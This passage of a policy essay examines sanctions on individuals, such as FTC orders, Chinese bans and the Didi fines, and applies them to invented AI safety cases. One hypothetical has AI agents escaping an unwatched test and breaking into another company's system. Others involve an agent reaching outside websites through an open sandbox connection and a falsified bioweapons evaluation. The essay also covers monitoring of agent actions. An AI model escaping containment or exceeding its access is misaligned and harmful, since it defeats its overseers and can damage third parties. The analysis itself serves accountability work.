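| Businesses that need a security programme | Any he controls that collects personal information | Any with data on at least 25,000 consumers, if he is majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security |
| Outside assessor for later businesses | Yes, if they collect the information online | No |
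| Length | 20 years | Ten years for the security duty |

The 25,000-consumer threshold avoids the problem Zuckerman complained about, since a single restaurant would rarely reach it. But Rellas could still own 40% of a company and advise its managers without triggering the duty, as long as he didn't act as a senior officer.

The lack of an outside assessor is probably a bigger weakness. Zuckerman's first assessment exposed a poor security programme before any new breach had occurred. When Rellas changes jobs, he must tell the FTC within 14 days and say whether the new company meets the threshold, but no independent expert has to check the company's security. The FTC can ask for records, though it would need a reason to do so.

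A similar order could continue to bind an AI executive who had neglected a model's security after they moved to another company. It might apply whenever that person ran a company that trained models with more than a set amount of computing power, or ran such a company's security team. The order should require an outside test of the new company's security. The threshold would need regular review because, in a few years, less computing power may be enough to train a dangerous model.

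### When the FTC can name an individual

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can restrict a person's future conduct if that person took part in the practice or had the authority to control it, so it doesn't have to connect a chief executive to a specific deceptive act. To make the person pay money, it must also show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it, or strongly suspected it and avoided finding out. The nuclear regulator's misconduct rule, by contrast, requires actual knowledge.

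Wilson (2022) sets out this test in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, citing a 2014 appeals court ruling, FTC v. Ross. Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case against Drizly but not the decision to name Rellas. She warned that the control test is so broad that the FTC could name the chief executive in most of its cases. The FTC had traditionally also considered how much the person knew and whether naming them was necessary.

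Wilson accepted that naming the owner of a small company can be necessary, because a fraudster might otherwise close the company and open another. But the FTC had not alleged that Rellas oversaw Drizly's data security day to day or had any expertise in it. In an earlier case against InfoTrax, by contrast, the FTC alleged that the chief executive had studied computer science and approved the security policies himself. Wilson also argued that a company can judge better than a regulator which risks need its chief executive's attention.

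Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, replied that running a large company is no excuse for neglecting legal duties. Khan (2022), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, explained that the order follows Rellas because executives sometimes move between companies despite a poor record. This answers one of Wilson's objections. An order against Drizly alone would not have protected customers of the next company Rellas ran, although Wilson was right that Drizly had to improve its security whether or not the FTC named him.

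Her other objection is harder to answer. The order makes Rellas responsible even if a new company's board refuses to pay for the security programme. He could resign, but that would not make customers any safer. An AI order could let an executive in this position report the refusal to the regulator, which could then act against the company.

The FTC might already be able to act against some AI safety violations. If a company falsely advertised that its model had passed a safety test, the FTC could name in its complaint an executive who controlled the claim, and perhaps an evaluator who falsified the result to support it. The FTC would have a weaker case if the company had made no public claim and no consumer had yet suffered harm.

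### China's bans on responsible people

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, penalises people as well as companies. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the regulator can fine the person directly in charge 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Prighter's *Chapter VII*, a translation of the law's penalty provisions. In serious cases, the personal fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan.

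In serious cases the regulator can also ban the person from serving as a director, supervisor, senior manager or head of personal information protection at "relevant" companies for a period it chooses. (Supervisors at a Chinese company oversee its directors and managers.) The law doesn't define which companies are relevant, so how far the ban reaches depends heavily on the regulator. A banned engineer could still do technical work outside those posts.

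The Cybersecurity Law contains a different ban, aimed mainly at people who break into networks, steal data or knowingly help others do so. Anyone who receives a police penalty for this is barred from cybersecurity management and key network-operations posts for five years. If the punishment is criminal, the ban is for life. Both bans are automatic, so nobody has to decide whether the person is still dangerous. This is a serious drawback of the five-year ban, because Chinese police can trigger it by imposing a short detention without a trial.

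This ban covers technical staff much better than a ban on serving as a director does. It would suit an engineer who stole a model's weights, because it would bar them from guarding another company's network. It would not cover a manager who carelessly let AI agents escape from a test, unless the authorities punished the manager for the resulting break-in. Operators of critical infrastructure must check the backgrounds of people in key posts, so they may notice a ban before hiring someone.

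The law took effect in June 2017, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, and its first amendments came into force on 1 January 2026. The amendments appear to have kept the five-year and lifetime bans. According to the law firm CMS, they tighten the liability of companies and of the staff responsible for violations. They also add provisions on AI, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes as state support for using AI in cybersecurity and for making AI programs more secure. This support does not include a ban for breaking AI safety rules.

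Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News (2026) that responsibility used to fall on the company or the post but now extends to the individual. He expects this to make cybersecurity staff more diligent. The amendments also direct regulators to reduce or waive penalties where China's general law on administrative penalties allows it. CCTV's report presents this as a reason for companies to correct their mistakes promptly, though it is too early to tell whether they will.

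### The fines on Didi's leaders

In July 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It also fined Didi's chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts each personal fine at $148,000 and the company's fine at more than 4% of annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%.

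The regulator found 16 violations, including the collection of facial-recognition data and of screenshots from users' phones. It said the violations began in 2015 and that Didi had pretended to comply with its demands. The regulator's only public explanation for penalising the two leaders was that they "had management responsibility for the illegal activities" (translated in Webster (2022), *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*). The regulator did not say what either of them had known or done. Its explanation resembles the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American drug law, but does not mention that doctrine's defence for managers who were powerless to prevent a violation.

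Each leader received the highest personal fine the Personal Information Protection Law allows, but it was small compared with the company's fine. A founder who owned 5% of a company in Didi's position would bear about 400 million yuan of the company's fine through that stake, which is 400 times the personal fine. The public blame that came with the personal fine probably mattered more than the money.

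The regulator announced no ban on either leader, even though it called the violations grave and "despicable" in character. It also kept part of the case secret on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot compare the penalties with everything it found. It is unclear how often Chinese authorities have used the bans in either law.

### A negotiated order or a ban in statute

The FTC can fit an order to what a person did. It banned Zuckerman from the surveillance business but let Rellas keep running companies, much as Elon Musk's settlement with the SEC left him in charge of Tesla. Both FTC orders also include supervision, which the Chinese bans lack. But a negotiated order depends on the person's willingness to settle. Zuckerman said that more than $300,000 in legal fees had forced him to settle. A wealthy AI founder might hold out for much milder terms.

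A statutory ban doesn't need the person's agreement, and its terms are public in advance, which should help deter violations if people expect the authorities to use it. But it can fit individual cases badly. An automatic five-year ban treats a young engineer who breaks into a network out of curiosity the same as one who sells stolen data, if both receive only a police penalty. A ban on senior posts also lets people continue in related work, as He Jiankui's return to gene research shows.

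Very little is known about whether either approach prevents violations. The FTC's record on Zuckerman shows that regular assessments can uncover poor security, but it is impossible to tell from one person's history whether he would have behaved worse without the order. There is no comparable public record for Rellas. Didi's leaders were not banned from senior posts, so their case provides no evidence about the effect of a ban. There are probably too few such orders to reliably compare executives who received them with similar executives who did not.

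An AI law could combine features of the US and Chinese orders. Congress could authorize a regulator to ban people from specified activities without their consent, and set a maximum length for the bans. The regulator could choose the activities and the supervision in each case, subject to court review. It should publish every order and the results of later assessments, with security details removed, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the orders work.

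## Comparing the tools on four AI cases

The sanctions that other industries use on individuals differ in whom they reach, how quickly they take effect and how people escape them.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Fault required | Speed | Length | Record kept | Evidence that it prevents harm | Main escape route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities industry bar | Registered staff of brokerage firms | Usually dishonesty or refusing to answer questions | Months to years | Usually permanent | Public website | Weak, with good evidence of leakage | Selling insurance |
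| Ban on company directors | Directors and senior managers | Unfitness to serve | Usually years | Two to 15 years in Britain, up to life in the US | Public orders | Weak | Running a private company (in the US) or acting as an "adviser" |
| Forfeiture and clawback | Staff with large share awards | Whatever the contract or law specifies | Weeks for forfeiture, longer for clawback | A single loss | Company announcements | Fair for accounting, none for safety | A new employer who replaces the lost shares |
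| Supervised practice | Licensed doctors | Negligence, misconduct or addiction | Months to years | Several years | Public orders and a database for employers | Fair for addiction, weak for carelessness | A lenient monitor |
| Debarment | People whose employers need public money or approval | Usually a conviction | Usually years | A few years to life | Public lists | Weak | Privately funded work |
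| Nuclear prohibition order | Anyone in licensed nuclear work | Deliberate misconduct | Immediate if urgent | Often one to five years | Public list | Weak | Denying knowledge |
| British senior manager rules | Approved senior managers | Failure to take reasonable steps | Usually years | A fine, or a ban with no fixed end | Public notices and references | Weak | A figurehead who takes the blame |
| FTC order | Executives who controlled a deceptive practice | Control is enough | Usually years | 10 to 20 years | Public orders | Very weak, because there are few cases | Work just outside the definition |

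The evidence ratings are judgements. "Weak" usually means that nobody has compared people who received the sanction with similar people who did not.

A regulator could combine several of these tools. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, in which she found that institutions with sanctions of varying severity were more likely to succeed. Frontier developers have little in common with those communities, but a regulator whose only sanction was a lifetime ban would probably hesitate to use it for negligence.

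### Values for the four cases

The four cases below and the numbers in the next table are invented. In each case, Congress has made safety frameworks binding and given a regulator all of these tools. The expected penalty is p × S, and the harm prevented over five years is r × H × T × (1 − L) × (1 − R).

| | Evaluator who falsifies a result | Executive who releases a model too early | Engineer who reports a mistake | Research head whose agents break in |
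|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the conduct (G) | $300,000 | $5 million | None | $300,000 |
| Cost of a five-year ban to the person (S) | $1.7 million | $4.3 million | $1.7 million | $4.3 million |
| Chance of a ban (p) | 10% | 25% | 100% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | $170,000 | $1.1 million | $1.7 million | $220,000 |
| Chance of a repeat each year (r) | 10% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Harm each time (H) | $50 million | $200 million | $5 million | $100 million |
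| Leakage (L) | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Replacement (R) | 20% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Harm the ban would prevent | $14 million | $80 million | $35,000 | $17.5 million |

A ban also deprives the public of the person's useful work. If that work is worth $1 million a year more than a successor's, a five-year ban has to prevent more than $5 million of harm to be worthwhile as incapacitation.

### An evaluator falsifies a result

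Under its safety framework, a developer may not release a model that succeeds at more than 10 of 40 tasks related to biological weapons. A new model succeeds at 14, but the evaluator reports 9 and collects a $300,000 bonus when the model launches on time.

At a 10% chance of a ban, the expected penalty is too small to deter this violation. Taking back the bonus as well would raise it only to about $200,000. If an outsider instead repeated a sample of the tests, and this raised the chance of a ban to 30%, the expected penalty would be $520,000, about the same as for a 20-year ban at a 10% chance.

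An industry ban fits this case well. The conduct was deliberate, a successor would probably be more honest, and the ban would prevent $14 million of harm. The nuclear regulator's rule would also apply, because it forbids knowingly giving false information about safety. A director ban wouldn't apply to the evaluator, who isn't a director. FDA-style debarment would first require a conviction.

If a manager had pressed for the false number, the next evaluator would face the same pressure. With replacement at 80%, banning the evaluator would prevent only $3.5 million of harm. The regulator should then ban the manager and could let the evaluator return under supervision in exchange for evidence.

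Safety evidence is often less clear than a count of 40 tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR added that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

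None of this is falsification. An evaluator who reads too much into a poor survey may be negligent or may disagree with METR. A regulator would need the original results, and the power to compare them with what the evaluator reported, to tell weak evidence from false evidence.

### An executive releases a model after it crosses a threshold

A model crosses a threshold in the company's framework that requires stronger safeguards before release. The safeguards will take two more months. The chief executive reads the report and releases the model anyway, and the value of the executive's shares rises by $5 million.

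Even if a five-year ban were certain, it would cost this executive less than that. But if the company had held back $40 million of the executive's shares and could cancel them, the expected penalty would rise to about $11 million. Forfeiture is therefore the best deterrent here, but a ban would still be useful because it would prevent $80 million of harm. The ban could be limited to approving releases and overruling safety staff, so the executive could keep running other parts of the business.

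Supervised practice would fail because an executive makes too few release decisions for a monitor to learn much. America's existing clawback rules would not apply because nobody has misstated the accounts. British-style responsibility fits well if the company has named the chief executive as the person who decides on releases. But if the board had also wanted the early release, replacement might be 90%, and the ban would prevent only $16 million of harm.

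It may also be hard to establish that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version conceded that the speed-up could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

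METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A tribunal could not fairly end someone's career over the difference between 1.97 and 2, and the dispute does not show that anyone at Anthropic broke a rule.

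A law could avoid this problem by regulating what executives do when they are uncertain. If credible estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the law could require the executive either to treat the model as having crossed it or to send every estimate to the regulator with written reasons for disagreeing. The violation would then be hiding an estimate, which is much easier to prove than a model's exact capability.

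### An engineer makes an honest mistake and reports it

An engineer sets up a sandbox for testing AI agents and leaves a network connection open. Overnight an agent sends a few harmless requests to outside websites. The engineer notices in the morning, closes the connection and reports the mistake the same day.

No sanction fits this case. The engineer gained nothing, so a penalty would have no temptation to offset. A ban would cost $5 million in lost work and prevent only about $35,000 of harm, because most engineers using the same confusing settings could make the same mistake.

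Even a mild penalty could backfire. Suppose an engineer who reports a mistake is always suspended, at a cost of $100,000, while one who hides it has a 20% chance of a one-year ban that costs $380,000. Hiding the mistake has an expected cost of $76,000, so the engineer does better by staying silent. If the report would have led the company to fix a fault with a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm, the penalty has an expected cost to the public of $2 million.

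The company may also depend on the engineer's report to obey the law, because it can't report an incident that its staff have hidden from it. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents including loss of control, unauthorised access to a model's weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

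The right response is to fix the settings, and perhaps have software check every sandbox before a test starts. The engineer should lose this protection only for conduct that was not an honest mistake, such as leaving the connection open to save time after a colleague had warned against it. If the engineer kept making the same careless mistake, supervised practice would be reasonable.

### Agents break into another company's system

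AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's system, although nobody told them to. Earlier, an engineer muted a noisy alert, an evaluator saw an agent scanning the network, and a security manager postponed a software fix. A project leader did not read a summary that mentioned all three problems. The head of research let the test run unwatched over a weekend, which kept the project on schedule and earned a $300,000 bonus.

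Suppose each of the four warnings had a 50% chance of leading someone to stop the test. The chance that all four would fail was about 6%. Replacing one of these people with someone who had a 60% chance of acting would reduce it only to 5%. If the head of research improved training and monitoring so that all four had a 60% chance, it would fall below 3%. (These figures assume that each person's chance is independent of the others'.)

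This arithmetic is a reason to hold the head of research responsible, but criminal law often can't. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines crimes that AI agents commit and describes the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody is clearly to blame. It considers five scenarios with four possible culprits in each, and finds no liability in nine of the 20 combinations. At least four of the nine concern the AI agent itself, so the gap is smaller than this count suggests. Krook still thinks a developer is "very unlikely" to be criminally liable when many agents act together, because intent and foresight are so hard to prove.

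The nuclear regulator's rule would have a similar weakness. If the regulator had only a 5% chance of proving that the head of research knew about the danger, the expected penalty would be $220,000, less than the bonus. If the British reasonable-steps test raised the chance of a sanction to 40%, the expected penalty would be $400,000, even if the fine and lost pay totaled only $1 million.

Of the other four, the engineer and the security manager might work under supervision for a year. The evaluator and the project leader may need only training, unless they understood the danger and ignored it. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would probably not allow an emergency order, because it covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight only above its threshold for catastrophic harm.

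### What a ban should cover

AI staff change employers so easily that a ban from one company would do little. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, at least 60% joined a large competitor (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Fortune (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic.

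California, where several of these companies are based, makes such moves easier. State law voids almost all contracts that stop a former employee from joining a competitor, and since 2024 this has covered contracts signed outside the state. If a company in San Francisco fired an evaluator for falsifying a test, a rival could hire that person the following week. The law would probably also void a promise to leave the industry after a safety violation. It would not prevent a ban authorised by Congress, because that doesn't depend on a contract.

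This freedom to change jobs also helps safety, since a researcher who objects to a dangerous release can resign without giving up their career. Lawmakers should therefore keep California's rule unchanged and let only a public authority impose industry-wide bans.

A list of banned job titles would be easy to evade by renaming the job, and a list of companies would soon be out of date. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. A start-up with that much money could train powerful models before a regulator added it to the list.

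Access is a better boundary. A ban could cover three activities wherever the person works:

- directing or carrying out training runs above a set amount of computing power
- copying, changing or unlocking the weights of a frontier model that its developer has not released
- conducting required safety tests on such a model, or approving its release

The regulator could restrict whichever activities match the violation. The evaluator in the first case would lose the right to conduct safety tests but could still write ordinary software for an AI company. Inspectors could check computing accounts and access logs, and they would have relatively few places to look because companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The regulator would need to revise the computing limit every year.

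### How long it should last and how it should end

A five-year ban could end a technical career just as a permanent one does, because the researcher would return knowing little about the current models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued for five years, task length would double 15 times and grow more than 30,000-fold.

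Short bans may therefore deter technical staff more than the lost pay suggests. A reasonable scale might be supervised practice for negligence, a ban of one or two years for recklessness and a ban of about five years for falsifying results. Someone who stole a model's weights might be banned indefinitely, with a right to apply to have the ban lifted after five years. These lengths are proposals, and no study shows which would work best.

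A fixed ban should end automatically, since otherwise a cautious regulator could keep extending it. For two years afterward, the regulator could require the person to tell each AI employer about the order and to get a second person's approval for any access to model weights. To end an indefinite ban, the person should have to give a truthful account of the violation and pass a current test of the skills the job requires.

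The regulator should also be able to suspend someone's access at once if there is good evidence of deliberate misconduct or urgent danger. The aviation deadlines, five days for a first answer and 60 for a full decision, would be sensible limits. The employer should keep paying the person in the meantime, but could move them to other work to avoid paying for idle time.

### Who should decide and what they should publish

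The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this officer. If Congress also let the officer ban people from the industry, one political appointee could write a rule, learn of a violation from a confidential report and end the career of the person responsible.

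Dividing these powers would be safer. The agency could investigate and bring the case, and a panel of judges with fixed terms could decide it after hearing engineers from outside the company as expert witnesses. A separate body would receive confidential reports. A person facing a ban of more than a year could choose a federal court instead of the panel, and anyone banned could appeal to a court on both the facts and the length of the ban.

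The public record should give the person's name, what they did, how serious their fault was, what they may not do and when the ban ends. Until the panel reaches a decision, only AI employers should be able to see a temporary suspension.

Trade secrets will make some decisions hard to explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel could do the same, and the banned person's lawyer should see all the evidence, under a duty of confidentiality. Otherwise nobody outside the panel could tell whether a ban was based on good evidence.

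### Objections to banning individuals

A company might protect its leaders by blaming a junior engineer, whom it could replace cheaply. To prevent this, the law could require the regulator to decide whether the responsible senior manager was at fault before banning anyone below them. The regulator should still be able to suspend a dangerous junior employee while it investigates. Junior staff who followed an order should face a ban only if they knew it was illegal, and giving evidence about the order should shorten the ban.

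Bans could also waste scarce safety expertise, though probably more by scaring people away from safety jobs than by removing people from them. If regulators banned people at FINRA's 2025 rate, only about six of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in the data Nolan reports would be banned each year. Even ten times that rate would affect 0.3% of them. Protecting people who make honest mistakes would reduce the fear of a ban, as would letting banned people continue safety research outside the activities the ban covers.

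Some banned people would move abroad. Nolan names the French company Mistral among those that gained most as DeepMind's share of research hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa shrank, and ByteDance and Sakana AI are hiring a growing share of researchers in Asia. Others could join projects that publish their models' weights. According to Stanford HAI, the best such model was only 3.3% behind the best closed one in March 2026, though the gap had been 0.5% in August 2024.

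With the values above, banning the evaluator would remain worthwhile until leakage exceeded 75%. That assumes the person would do no more harm in the new job, but they might do more at an open-weight project, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Agreements with other countries to recognise each other's bans would help, and American computing providers could refuse to let a banned person direct a large training run from abroad. Neither measure would stop someone who joined a well-funded developer in a country that ignored the ban.

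Bans could also become a way to silence critics. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and had later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The decision ended his work as a government adviser. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary voided it, finding that the commission had not followed its own rules.

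An AI company could similarly respond to an employee's public warning about a model by accusing them of mishandling confidential information, or a government could pursue researchers who criticised its policies. The law should list the violations that can lead to a ban, and exclude criticism and good-faith reports to regulators, Congress or the press about danger. An employer's accusation should not be enough without independent evidence. These rules would make abuse harder but could not undo the harm from a wrongful suspension, which is a strong argument for short deadlines and for a panel whose members the government can't dismiss.

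Finally, the company may hire someone else to do the same thing. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, according to Nolan, and Anthropic hired 22 such staff for each one who left. These companies could fill most vacancies quickly. The regulator should therefore find out what pushed the banned person to break the rule and make the company change that. In the case of the weekend test, it could forbid the company to run agents unattended and make it cancel bonuses that depend on meeting the test schedule.

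### Whether bans still work when AI does the research

AI systems now do a large share of the work that a ban is supposed to stop. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a September Reuters report published by KSL. Claude collaborates on more than 90% of the work but does not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. It also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May.

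People at OpenAI still decide what needs doing while agents handle limited pieces of the work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI aims to have a more independent "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Outsiders can't easily check how much research AI does. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

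A banned researcher may need only a computer and a paid account to keep doing some research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% with about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which suggests small experiments run from home may not be enough to improve a frontier model.

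Frontier training still takes far more computing than $18,000 can buy, and outsiders can't get the weights of an unreleased model. A ban on access to both would therefore prevent much of the harm, while a ban on employment alone would prevent less each year. The main gap is that a former colleague still at the company could pass a banned head of research's instructions on to agents. Leakage might then rise from 30% to 80%, and the harm prevented by the ban would fall from $17.5 million to $5 million.

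The order should therefore forbid directing restricted work through another person or an AI agent. The company's monitoring could help to enforce this. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time and screened every action before it took place. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. If logs from similar screening recorded who gave each instruction, inspectors could look for work that a banned person seemed to be directing. They would still miss advice that a banned person gave a colleague in conversation and the colleague typed in as their own.

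Each group of agents could also have a named person who answers for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests something similar for licensed professions, where a registered individual would answer for an AI system's work and professional discipline would extend to that work. But *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that liability can seem unfair and ineffective when people can't fully monitor or control their agents. The named person should therefore be required to take reasonable steps, such as limiting what the agents can access and making sure someone can stop them, but not to guarantee that the agents never do harm.

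Automation also changes which people are worth banning. If agents could take over an engineer's coding the next morning, banning the engineer would prevent very little. People still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, so removing a reckless research head could matter more than before. A company might also replace its evaluators with agents, which no regulator can ban. The law should still require a person to check the original results and sign the safety report.
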